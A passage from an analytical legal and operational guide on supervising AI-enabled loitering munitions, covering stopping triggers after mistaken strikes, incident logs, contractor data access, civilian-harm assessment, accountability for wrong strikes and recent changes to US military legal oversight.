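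The staff expected 9.8 strikes in 40 minutes, eight of them wrong. If the strikes are spread evenly over the search, the number expected during a six-minute delay is:

- all strikes: 9.8 ÷ 40 × 6 = 1.5
- wrong strikes: 8 ÷ 40 × 6 = 1.2

After hitting the first van, the munitions would therefore hit, on average, at least one more civilian vehicle before the order reached them. If the commander had authorised the operations officer to suspend the mission, and the drone was already overhead, the delay might fall to two minutes and the expected number of further wrong strikes to 0.4.

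A sudden software fault would cause harm much faster. If the munitions began to classify every vehicle as a tank, they would encounter about 20 vehicles a minute in Area B, and all 20 munitions could strike within about one minute, compared with about four minutes in Area A. A six-minute procedure would finish too late in both areas, so only the number of munitions in the air would limit the harm.

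The brigade may also have to detect unexpected behavior itself. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of AI projects, told KJZZ that the Pentagon encourages real-time monitoring of its AI systems only in a 2021 memo, not in a department instruction. The staff should name the person who will check each strike, because there may be no one else checking.

### A stopping trigger

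The commander can decide before launch how many wrong strikes will end the mission. In Area A, the staff expects 12.8 strikes, of which two are wrong, so the chance that any one strike is wrong is 2 ÷ 12.8, or 15.6%. If the strikes are independent, the chance of at least three wrong strikes among the first four is:

4 × 0.156³ × 0.844 + 0.156⁴ ≈ 1.3%

If the predicted rates held, that would happen about once in 75 such missions, so when it happens, the commander has good reason to suspect that the rates no longer hold. The next table compares possible triggers. Its last column assumes that the munition has begun to mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for tanks, perhaps because of the harvest.

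| Wrong strikes among the first four | Chance if the test rates hold | Chance if the error rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 49% | 93% |
| At least two | 12% | 66% |
| At least three | 1.3% | 28% |

A trigger of three wrong strikes rarely stops a munition that is working as tested, but it misses a fivefold increase in errors more than two times in three. It does catch gross faults. If the munition mistook every vehicle for a tank, there would be a 98% chance that at least three of its first four strikes were wrong. A trigger of two would catch the fivefold increase about two times in three, but the brigade would stop needlessly in about one mission in eight.

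The brigade could set two limits. After two wrong strikes, the commander would hold the next launch until the staff had examined both strikes. After a third, the mission would end immediately and the brigade would warn other units.

The staff has to set the trigger before launch. An officer who has spent days planning the attack will be tempted to explain away each bad strike, and a trigger chosen after the strikes no longer has the 1.3% false-alarm rate. The staff also has to calculate the trigger separately for each area. In Area B, at least three of the first four strikes would be wrong 84% of the time even if the munition performed exactly as tested, so meeting the trigger there would mostly show that the plan was bad.

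One known wrong strike requires a legal judgement, even when it is statistically unsurprising. There is about an even chance of at least one wrong strike among the first four in Area A, so the strike on the harvester is not evidence of a fault. But the commander now knows that there are harvesters in the fields and that the munition will attack them, which the judgement about civilian harm at launch did not take into account. If the commander can reasonably expect the munition to attack more harvesters, the attack has to stop or change, for example by confining the search to a road with no farm machinery on it. A commander who continues without considering this may also face criminal liability. The trigger can give the commander an additional reason to stop, but it cannot justify continuing the attack.

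### When stopping exposes friendly troops

Suppose the tanks in Area A are advancing on an American company, and three of the first four strikes have hit civilian vehicles. If the commander suspends the attack, the company may face 11 tanks.

In the American view, the safety of the attacker's own forces is part of the military advantage, so it can justify a commander in accepting more incidental harm. But it cannot make a harvester a military objective, and a commander who knows that the munitions are mostly selecting farm machinery can no longer treat each strike as an attack on a tank.

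A failing weapon also gives the company little protection. If one strike in four now hits a tank, which is a rough estimate from four strikes, the eight remaining munitions would destroy about two tanks and six civilian vehicles, and the company would still face nine tanks. It would be better off if the brigade fired artillery at the tanks the drone crew can see, moved the company back, or set the munitions to wait for the operator's consent before each dive. The staff needs to arrange at least one of these before launch, because the commander will find it very hard to act on the trigger if the company's survival depends entirely on the munitions.

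Deciding whether to switch off a defensive weapon is harder when it mostly works. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six Army Reserve soldiers. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, US and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks that day, but nobody detected this drone. A surviving officer alleged that the post had no dedicated protection against such drones. Nobody had switched off a weapon there, but the attack shows that a single gap in a defence can be deadly.

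Suppose an autonomous gun protecting a similar post has just fired at a friendly medical helicopter. If the commander shuts the gun down, the next drone may get through, but if the gun keeps firing, it may kill a helicopter crew. The commander can ground flights within the gun's range or reroute them. The gun's crew might also restrict it to one sector, or require human consent for slow targets and keep automatic mode for fast ones.

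If none of this can be done in time, a commander under heavy attack could reasonably keep the gun running for a few minutes. The drones are lawful targets, and the risk to friendly aircrew is mainly a matter of military judgement. If an airliner might enter the gun's range, the law's protection of civilians applies, and the commander would need to have the airspace closed or require an operator to approve every shot. The staff should make these decisions before the gun arrives, because nobody will make them well during an attack.

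### Stopping every copy

Unlike a jammed fin, which may be confined to one munition, a software error is present in every munition with the same software version. If such an error makes one munition classify a harvester as a tank, a neighbouring brigade may be about to launch others that will do the same.

Armies can already suspend a whole production lot of ammunition when one shell explodes too early, until specialists have examined it. For software, the equivalent of the lot is every system with the same version and settings, wherever the Army keeps it, and that may include systems other than munitions. If the reconnaissance drone uses the same recognition software to highlight tanks, the same error may mislead its crew, so the brigade can't count on the crew as an independent check.

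An automatic ban has two drawbacks. An enemy who learned that one wrong strike would ground every munition could provoke such a strike, for instance by putting a heater and a false turret on a civilian truck. Units in other terrain would also lose a weapon that works well there. A short hold would avoid most of these problems. The Army could stop using every copy for a day while engineers run the recorded pictures through the same version of the software. If the software fails only on harvesters, units in the desert could resume using the weapon while the ban remained in force for farmland. A fault with no visible cause justifies a longer and wider ban, since nobody can tell which places are safe.

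### Protecting people near the strike

The parties to a conflict must search for the wounded and care for them as far as circumstances allow. If American troops are near the harvester, the commander can send medics. If it is behind enemy lines, the brigade may only be able to warn the local authorities or a relief organisation and hold its fire around the site.

People will come to the wreck, and within minutes neighbours, an ambulance and a tractor may be beside the hot metal. Another munition might classify one of these as a tank. The operator should therefore add the site to the no-strike locations at once, or stop the search if the munitions don't accept changes in flight. Rescuers also need to know whether the warhead exploded and whether any unexploded munition has landed nearby.

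### The logs an investigator needs

Since the wreck alone cannot explain the strike, the brigade should save:

- the sensor images from the first detection to impact, with the software's score for the vehicle at each moment;
- the software version, the recognition threshold, the target list, the boundary and the no-strike locations loaded into the munition;
- the munition's position, mode, fault messages and link status, with times from synchronised clocks;
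- a recording of the operator's screen, and every command the operator sent, with any acknowledgement from the munition;
- the drone crew's video and the radio traffic;
- the mission order, the legal advice and the staff's estimate of civilian traffic.

It is easy to forget to record what the operator's screen showed. An image stored in the munition might clearly show a harvester while the operator saw only the word "tank". Without a recording of the screen, an investigator could blame the operator for ignoring something that never appeared on it.

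A loitering munition destroys its memory when it strikes, so it has to transmit the important data before impact. The lawyer should ask what data reaches the ground station and how long the station keeps it. Munitions that found no target land at the disposal point with their memories intact, and may have flown over the same harvester without attacking it. The engineer platoon should not reset or update them until someone has copied the data. The programme office must also keep a working copy of the old software, because nobody can reproduce the mistake once every munition runs the new version.

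### When a contractor holds the logs

The munition may send its data to the manufacturer's servers in a format that only the manufacturer can read. The brigade commander cannot simply order the company to hand the data over, because normally only a contracting officer can direct a contractor on the government's behalf. An officer conducting an ordinary Army investigation generally cannot subpoena a company. The Pentagon's inspector general can, and criminal investigators can seek a warrant, but both routes take time, and the servers may delete old recordings in the meantime.

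The contractor's interests may also conflict with the investigation. If the logs show that its engineers knew about harvesters, the company could lose the contract. Even honest engineers may prefer the explanation that the operator was at fault, so the investigator needs the raw data as well as the company's summary.

Contracts can prevent most of these difficulties. The contract should give the government a complete copy of the logs soon after each flight, a tool to read them, and the right to show them to an outside expert. It should also require the company to preserve everything once it learns of an incident and to report faults it discovers itself. The White House memorandum requires safeguards against companies disabling AI systems, but does not specifically require access to incident logs. However, its definition of "AI incident response" includes detection and analysis, which are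 impossible without those logs.

If the contract lacks these terms, the lawyer can ask the contracting officer to get the company's written promise, before the mission, to preserve the data. If the company refuses, the commander should know before launch that nobody may be able to explain a mistaken strike.

### Reporting a possible violation

The 2020 edition of Directive 2311.01, on the department's law of war programme, requires service members, civilian employees and contractor personnel who accompany the forces to report possible violations of the law of war. They normally report through the chain of command but can also go to a military lawyer, the military police, a chaplain or an inspector general. An incident is reportable if a commander or another responsible official determines from credible information that it may involve a violation. Information is credible if a reasonable commander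 would think it accurate enough to justify a further look.

The strike on the harvester may have been a lawful mistake if the commander took feasible precautions and reasonably judged the expected harm acceptable. But the report should go up the chain of command if there is credible information that the brigade used an untested version, ignored a warning about the harvest or kept launching after the trigger. The commander who ordered the attack is badly placed to decide alone whether to report, so the lawyer should advise reporting in doubtful cases.

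The first report should describe what the munition did without assigning a cause. If the form has a box for "malfunction", an honest officer may leave it empty because every part worked, and the programme office may never hear about the harvesters. The programme office and other units with the same software version need a short warning within the hour, even if it gives only that version, the type of vehicle and the conditions.

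### Civilian harm, and who is left to assess it

Commands must assess civilian harm even if no one broke the law. Under Instruction 3000.17, which the Pentagon issued in December 2023, they must consider reports of harm from any source and assess whether a US operation more likely than not harmed civilians. Commands can respond by acknowledging the harm, expressing condolences, providing medical help or making a payment. A farmer whose brother died in the harvester could receive a payment even if the strike was lawful.

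The instruction was part of a programme the Pentagon launched in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme also called for more planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, went from 16 of these staff to one, although it had said it needed at least nine.

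Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays an investigation by The Intercept, gives Central Command's earlier number of civilian harm reduction staff as 10. It also reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub for research and training, fell from 40 people to nine. When the British monitoring group Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of casualties, it learned that the command had no way to handle such reports. The original investigation, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

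Hegseth made these cuts against the advice of his commanders. In early 2025 he offered them three options, and nine chose the mildest, a 65% cut in staff. Two others asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that losing staff would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Rose (2026) reports in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that lawmakers have since warned that the administration may be violating the law.

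The Pentagon may partly reverse the cuts. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, who would help with investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. ProPublica reported that the plan would let all the regional commands rebuild their teams, and several officials said that the commanders supported it. The targeting doctrine revised that month also contains new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg was one of its key updates, but the new doctrine will achieve little without enough people to apply it.

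For the brigade, this means a report about the harvester might reach a theatre headquarters that has one person to handle it. The staff judge advocate should check whether the 2023 version of Instruction 3000.17 still applies, and ask the commander to name a brigade officer who will receive reports from local people, compare them with the strike log and keep the file. The log matters because the national figures are incomplete. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that count left out deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

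### The investigation

In the U.S. Army, a commander can appoint an officer to investigate under Regulation 15-6, and criminal investigators take over if there are signs of a crime. The officer should come from outside the mission and work with an engineer who is not employed by the manufacturer. If the weapon mistook a harvester for a target, for example, they can run the saved images through the same software version, then change one feature at a time, such as the harvester's heat or speed, to find out what caused the mistake. They should also compare the strike with the predictions made before launch, first checking whether the test vehicles included any harvesters.

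The investigation of the school strike at Minab shows how slowly findings can reach the people who need them. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a US air strike hit an elementary school there and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Truthout identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, so this was not a failure of an autonomous weapon. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites Bloomberg's report that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and excessive reliance on AI.

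The investigation began in March and had been nearly complete for months by October, officials said, but Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the remaining staff of the Center of Excellence said they were not allowed to investigate such incidents.

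A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations.

Investigators should send out technical findings as soon as they have them, without deciding who was at fault. An investigation that may end a career has to be careful, and some delay is reasonable, but a unit about to launch the same munition cannot wait for it to finish. Other brigades can change their plans once they know, for example, that this version mistakes harvesters for tanks.

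### Correcting the fault and returning the weapon to use

The brigade's quickest correction may be to keep the munition away from farmland until the harvest ends, which requires no change to the software. Retraining the software on pictures of harvesters takes longer because someone also has to test the new version on other vehicles, as with the update for tanks covered in tires.

If the engineers use AI to write the fix, the Pentagon's September 2026 software rules require them to treat that code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, MeriTalk reports. The rules also forbid developers from entering non-public department information into unapproved generative AI tools. A contractor's engineer who pasted the munition's flight logs into a commercial chatbot would probably break that rule.

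A retrained munition may need a new weapon review or new senior approval, depending on how much has changed. The requirement is less clear when an incident reveals a danger but nobody changes the weapon. ExecutiveGov describes a rule against repeating safety reviews of counter-drone systems, with an exception only for a material change that creates new risk. Suppose an interceptor starts to strike hang gliders in spring. The exception is better read as covering this case, because the presence of hang gliders is a material change in how the services use the interceptor. The lawyer should put that argument in writing, since an official could argue that the rule blocks a second review when the system itself has not changed.

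Whoever stopped the weapon, or a superior, should decide when units may use it again. If the Army has withdrawn the munition, a brigade commander cannot bring it back, even if the tanks have returned. The decision should rest on evidence about the particular failure. Even after 100 trials with harvesters and no wrong strikes, the weapon could still plausibly make an average of up to 0.6 wrong strikes in an area with 20 harvesters. The commander might accept that risk for an important target, or wait for more tests.

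The Army can return the munition to service in stages. It might first allow only four at a time, in areas without farm machinery and with a drone crew watching, and relax those limits as the results come in. Operators also have to practise with the new version, because an operator who has learned to call off every strike near a field may keep doing so after the fault is fixed. If the ban on farmland remains, each new mission order has to include it, since the next crew may never have heard about the harvester.

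## Who answers for a wrong strike, and what legal advice can do

The farmer whose brother died in the harvester may receive a payment even if nobody broke the law. If he asks who has to answer for the death, the reply depends on whether he means the United States, the commander or the commander's superiors, and on whether he wants a criminal conviction or would accept the end of an officer's career.

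### Four forms of responsibility

| Form | Who answers | What someone has to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The United States | Its forces breached an international obligation | Reparation |
| Liability for one's own decision | The commander, or anyone else who took part | A crime, usually with intent or gross negligence | Conviction |
| Command responsibility | A superior | People under the superior's control committed crimes that the superior culpably failed to prevent or punish | Conviction |
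| Administrative discipline | Anyone in the chain of command | Poor judgement or a broken rule | Reprimand or loss of command |

A state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford, an Army lawyer, suggests that a state would also be responsible for the unanticipated acts of an autonomous weapon, because it has "empowered" the weapon to carry out government functions. He bases this on a rule about people and entities outside the regular government, which is an awkward fit for a munition. The brigade's state is responsible without that rule, because the soldiers who launch the munition belong to its armed forces.

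A state does not breach its obligations if a wrong strike was a lawful mistake. If the United States did breach an obligation, it owes full reparation, but the farmer may struggle to find a court with jurisdiction.

A prosecutor who charges the commander with a war crime has to prove the commander's state of mind, and Ford writes that simple negligence is not enough. Without intent, the commander's conduct must be "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards", a test Ford takes from the legal scholar Antonio Cassese. Under American military law, a court-martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for simple negligence, but that is a much less serious offence.

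The prosecutor also has to connect the commander's decision to the death. Ford contrasts a missile that destroys a civilian airliner ten seconds after launch with a weapon that someone activates in January and that shoots down an airliner in April. The person who launched the missile plainly caused the deaths. Whether the person who activated the weapon in January did so depends on how well it could distinguish civilian from military aircraft, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested it in that environment. The 12-minute search in the specimen order is much closer to the missile case, so the brigade commander could hardly deny having a part in what the munition hit.

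The Army can relieve or reprimand a commander without proving a crime. These penalties are appropriate for an officer whose planning was careless but not outrageous. The drawback for the farmer is that the Army is judging its own officer and may not publish the result.

### Why a munition is not a subordinate

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to deal with crimes by people under them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out three requirements in the Čelebići case. The superior must have had control over those who committed the crimes, known or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the perpetrators.

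A munition that dives at a harvester commits no crime, because it has no intent and does not know that the driver is a civilian. Nobody can punish it either. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, adds that commanders must make their subordinates aware of their legal duties, which is impossible with software that works on statistical patterns. He thinks courts should instead consider the direct liability of the operator, the programmer or whoever else made the decision.

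Ford accepts that a machine is not a "subordinate" under the Geneva Conventions, although a dictionary definition would allow a thing to be one. Prosecutors do not always have to name the soldiers who committed a crime if they can show that the soldiers belonged to a unit under the superior's control. That rule does not make a machine a subordinate, because such a unit consists of people, who can commit crimes. Ford also accepts that a weapon autonomous enough to disobey would break the relationship between superior and subordinate on which command responsibility depends.

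Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls soldiers autonomous weapons because they also use judgement that no commander can fully predict. He argues that armies may rely on soldiers because training and responsible command make it likely that they will follow the law, and he would field autonomous machines only if someone could validate similar confidence in them. The threat of a court-martial cannot deter the munition, so that confidence has to come from tests and from the limits on its use.

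In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), also an Army lawyer, still finds the doctrine a useful model for human control. He wants commanders to be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate its unexpected actions. None of this requires treating the munition as a criminal, so he and Kgomosotho disagree less than it first appears. Miller also argues that the duties to train troops and investigate violations keep commanders accountable when a weapon does something unforeseen. They do, but a commander who neglects those duties answers for the neglect, which may not satisfy someone who wants a person held responsible for the strike itself.

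The doctrine still applies to the people who use the weapon and their commanders. If a battalion officer deliberately launches munitions at a village, and the brigade commander learns of it and does nothing, the commander may be liable, just as if the officer had used mortars.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that these rules leave a gap:

1. When an attack wrongly kills civilians, some person should be criminally liable.
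2. People are criminally liable only for harm that they intended, knew about or allowed through gross negligence.
3. The weapon is not a person, so it cannot be liable.
4. An autonomous weapon can kill civilians although nobody who built, approved or launched it had any of these states of mind.
5. Therefore an autonomous weapon can wrongly kill civilians and leave nobody criminally liable, although somebody should be.

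Engineers may be especially hard to prosecute because they do much of their work in peacetime. Ford cites the scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no war crimes case that supports liability for acts committed before the conflict began.

Defenders of the existing law reply that a human chose the area, the time and the number of munitions when releasing the weapon, and that a court can judge that choice. If the commander did not know what the weapon might attack, releasing it among civilians may have been grossly negligent. Ford regards test results as important evidence, because a commander who has learned from them that a weapon cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants can no longer plead ignorance. This reply defeats the fourth premise in many realistic cases.

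A commander may ask the right questions, receive reassuring answers and release the munitions over ground with few civilians, and one munition may still hit a harvester. If the mistake was honest and reasonable, it may leave nobody criminally liable.

But the same is true of a tank gunner who reasonably mistakes a harvester for a tank. The fair comparison is between the munition and this gunner, though the gap looks alarming if we instead compare the munition with a soldier who murders a farmer. Few people think the gunner should go to prison for an honest mistake, so the first premise is too broad.

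Kgomosotho objects to calling a machine's failure a "mistake", because the law excuses mistakes on the basis of a person's judgement and good faith. He is right that a court should examine the commander's belief rather than the munition's classification of the target. But he goes too far in equating "unintended engagements" with indiscriminate attacks, because a strike can go wrong even when the commander aimed it at a military objective and took every feasible precaution.

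The argument is more persuasive when many people are each slightly careless. Suppose the testers left harvesters out of the tests, the engineers noticed but assumed that units would avoid farmland, the reviewing lawyer did not ask, and the brigade did not check the harvest date. None of them was grossly negligent, yet together they sent an unsuitable weapon into a field full of farmers. Criminal law deals badly with such cases, and state responsibility deals with them better because the United States answers for the conduct of all its officials. However, another state or a court must be able to take up the claim.

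### Three versions of the mission

The commander's liability depends heavily on what the commander knew and when. In each version below, the brigade attacks in Area A during the harvest and a munition kills the driver of a harvester.

Suppose the commander asked whether anyone had tested this software version on harvesters, and the programme office replied that testers had found no errors, but it had looked up the results for a different version. The commander is unlikely to be criminally liable. Miller notes, though, that commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. If the reply named the wrong version and nobody at the brigade noticed, that was careless, but hardly gross negligence. An official who knowingly gave a false answer may have committed an offence. The United States could arguably be in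 breach even if the commander was blameless, because one of its offices had the information that another needed.

If the commander never asked, the consequences depend on why. If the staff prepared the attack well and nobody realised that the harvest had begun, the omission is at most simple negligence, which could lead to a reprimand or perhaps a charge of dereliction. A commander who drove past the harvesters that morning is in a worse position. So is one who refused to read the test results because they might delay the launch, since the refusal suggests that the commander suspected what they would show.

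Now suppose the drone crew reports that three of the first four strikes hit harvesters, and the commander launches four more munitions without changing anything. That many wrong strikes would be very unlikely if the tested error rates still held, and the commander knows more harvesters are in the fields. The early strikes may still have been honest mistakes, but the commander can no longer use the original test results to excuse later ones. A court could well find gross negligence, or intent if the evidence showed that the commander meant to accept the drivers' deaths.

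Command responsibility could also apply to this last version if the division commander knew what the brigade was doing and let it continue, because the person committing the crime would be a human subordinate.

A written record of questions and answers would help an investigator tell these cases apart.

| Version | Entry in the record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
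| Misinformed | A question about harvesters, with the answer, the official's name and the time | The commander asked before launch and received a reassuring answer | Whether the answer was true, and whether the commander should have doubted it |
| Did not ask | Nothing about harvesters | Nobody raised the question, if the record is otherwise complete | Whether anyone knew about the harvest |
| Continued | A report of three wrong strikes, followed by an order to launch | The commander knew of the strikes before giving the order | Whether the commander had a reason that the log omits |

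The record can therefore protect one commander and convict another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an Australian civil case about The Star Entertainment Group. The court found that two senior executives had breached their duty of care, partly by failing to inform the board of risks or escalate them properly, but it dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors. Company law differs greatly from the law of armed conflict, but a record of who warned whom, and when, could matter just as much to a brigade. An intelligence officer who can show that a warning about the harvest reached the commander at 0940 has a good defence against the charge of keeping quiet.

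### What legal advice changes

A commander who takes legal advice still makes the decision. Asking for advice is some evidence of good faith, and in a doubtful case a careful legal opinion may show that a reasonable commander could have thought the attack lawful. But the advice does not give the commander immunity. In American military courts, a mistake about the law is ordinarily no defence, and a lawyer's assurance does not by itself change that.

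The advice also covers only the attack that the commander described. Suppose the commander told the staff judge advocate about the 12 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles but withheld a scout's report of harvesters. In that case, the lawyer approved a different attack from the one that took place. Withholding the report could count against the commander, because it suggests that the commander knew it was important. The lawyer should list the facts the advice relies on, so that later readers can see what the commander left out.

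A staff judge advocate's client is the Army, not the commander personally. The commander should not count on keeping the advice from investigators, and needs a separate lawyer once there is any suspicion of a crime.

Ford argues that planners and commanders who knowingly use a weapon where it cannot tell civilians from combatants could share liability for the resulting crime. A lawyer who knew of this limitation and helped them justify the attack might also be liable.

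### Knowledge, time and independence

Lawyers need enough technical knowledge to question an impressive accuracy figure. According to Breaking Defense, General Murray said in 2021 that the Army had considered Cold War tank gunners ready for battle when they correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on flash cards, and that experimental algorithms could now reach about 98.8%. But if software with that accuracy mistook 1.2% of civilian vehicles for tanks, it would make 9.6 wrong strikes in Area B, more than the eight expected from the brigade's munition.

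The lawyer needs time mainly to establish the facts. Explaining proportionality to an experienced commander takes a minute, but the programme office may need a day to find out whether anyone tested the munition on harvesters. A lawyer who joins the planning the day before can wait for the answer, but a lawyer brought in ten minutes before launch can only tell the commander which facts nobody has checked.

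Advice is also of little use if the lawyer is afraid to say no, and the commander who wants to attack may have great influence over the lawyer's career. A 2004 federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with military lawyers' independent legal advice to commanders. Staff judge advocates may also communicate directly with the lawyers of higher commands. These protections work best when senior lawyers will support a junior one in a dispute, so it matters to a brigade's lawyer who runs the legal corps.

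### Changes to the legal corps since 2025

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He claimed they would be "roadblocks to orders" from the president, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*.

He ordered that review in March 2026, arguing that the services' legal offices had become bloated and duplicative over more than 20 years, which kept lawyers from advising commanders in the field, "where seconds and minutes count". natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site summarising a Military.com report, adds that the review covers operational law and whether to move some posts from uniformed lawyers to civilians.

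A memorandum of 8 May created a panel to review the whole military legal system over the long term. The department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, oversees the panel, which reports to Hegseth, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). The year before, Hegseth had disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress. He said the new one would cut bureaucracy and help commanders "lead decisively".

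Some military lawyers agree that the system needs reform. Ira Rushing, a lawyer in the Mississippi National Guard, told Military Times that boards were taking a year or more to deal with discharge upgrades and corrections to records, and that defence lawyers lacked resources. But Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, thinks Hegseth wants to remove legal guardrails from military operations. Lepper said Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers were slowing battlefield decisions. Eugene Fidell of Yale Law School pointed out that the Pentagon can also strongly influence the law, since it proposes legislation to Congress.

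Hegseth's complaint about duplication may be justified, and a brigade would benefit if the Army moved lawyers from headquarters into the field. The dismissals are harder to defend as a way of improving advice. A lawyer who has seen superiors lose their jobs as potential "roadblocks" may hesitate to tell a commander that a plan is unlawful. Lepper infers this concern from Hegseth's statements, not from a documented case of a lawyer softening advice on a weapon, but such a case would be hard to discover from outside.

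The department has also lent military lawyers to civilian agencies. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, reported that a Senate measure would require an investigation into the use of roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, put the number moved to such jobs only in the dozens, and reported that Republican lawmakers had removed a proposed limit. A bipartisan provision would have the Government Accountability Office examine the effect on readiness and morale, according to Novelly (2026), in *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*. These assignments seem inconsistent with Hegseth's aim of sending more lawyers to advise commanders in the field.

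Some legal posts may also lose rank. In September Hegseth ordered cuts that would lower the posts of chief prosecutor and chief defence counsel at Guantánamo Bay to the rank of colonel or Navy captain. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Delays Pentagon Rank Cuts for Top Guantánamo Lawyers* (2026) reports a delay until July 2027, but RadarOnline is a tabloid and the delay needs better confirmation. Neither officer advises on weapons, but a military lawyer of lower rank generally has less influence over generals.

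Demand for legal advice on autonomous weapons is likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new four-star command to oversee the rollout of autonomous and robotic systems, according to AP's *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals*. On 4 November the department still described a review of the military legal system as "forthcoming", according to Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026).

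### Legal advice at machine speed

If no lawyer can keep up with a weapon, software might check its actions instead. Blycha and colleagues propose a system for AI agents, which they define broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. An organisation would register each agent to a responsible legal person and write the limits of its authority in a form a computer can apply. Before the agent acted, a "legal interlock" would compare the proposed act with those limits and the relevant law. It could refer an unresolved matter to a named person, and would record the result.

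Such software could help the brigade enforce limits that are easy to state. It could block a launch after 1025, a strike on a target outside the boundary or the use of a munition with the wrong software version. It would do this faster and more consistently than a tired officer, and its log would help an investigator.

Software that applies the law faster would not have saved the man in the harvester. The munition had classified the vehicle as a tank, so software that relied on this classification would have approved the strike. The brigade needed better information about the vehicle, which applying the law faster would not have provided.

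Proportionality is harder to automate because a programmer would have to choose a number for "excessive" harm, and the commander might then apply the programmer's judgement without realising it. If the software refers a doubtful case to an operator, it should block the strike until the operator approves.

A chatbot can discuss open-ended legal questions, but its answer may rest on the wrong body of law. Blycha and colleagues describe two Australian directors who asked ChatGPT how to deal with a fellow director who was also a minority shareholder. They followed a strategy based on employment law instead of company law, and a court found in 2026 that they had acted oppressively. The judge said that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of advisor". A military chatbot could make a similar mistake by applying peacetime rules on self-defence to a tank battle, and the commander would still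 have to answer for the attack.

Legal checks done by software can't be influenced by a lawyer's fear for their career, but they can be changed by whoever controls the settings. An official who found the checks too strict could relax them for every brigade at once, and this would be much harder to notice than dismissing a lawyer. The Army would need to record each change and have lawyers outside the command approve it.

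Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of their system as an open question, so a commander has no good reason yet to rely on it when deciding whether to attack. A staff judge advocate could still use simpler software to check the fixed limits in the specimen order, which might free an extra half-hour to phone the programme office and ask about harvesters.
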